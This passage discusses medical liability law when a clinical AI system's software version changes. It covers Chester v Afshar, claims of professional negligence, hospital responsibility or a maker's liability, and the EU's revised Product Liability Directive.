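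The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dealt with a similar problem in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage from an operation on her back, and the damage occurred. She said that a warning would have led her to postpone the operation and seek more advice, but did not claim that she would never have had it. The risk would have been the same on another day. The judges held the surgeon liable by three votes to two, because otherwise the duty to warn would have meant little for patients like her. English courts have since read the decision narrowly, but it could help a patient who would have waited for a new version of the AI system to be tested, if she first proved that the doctor should have told her about the new version.

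Some patients' cases will better fit a claim that does not depend on what the patient would have decided if she had known about the version. Santangelo and colleagues suggest that the main issue may be professional negligence if a clinician follows an obviously implausible output, or the hospital's responsibility if it failed to test the system or train its staff. If the product fails despite proper use, the claim is more naturally against its maker.

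The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will make claims against makers easier. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A radiotherapy machine sold in 2024 generally stays under the older rules, though it is less clear which rules apply if it gets a heavily revised software version in 2027. The presumption helps patients only in claims against those responsible for the product. National law still governs causation in a claim that a doctor should have disclosed the software version.
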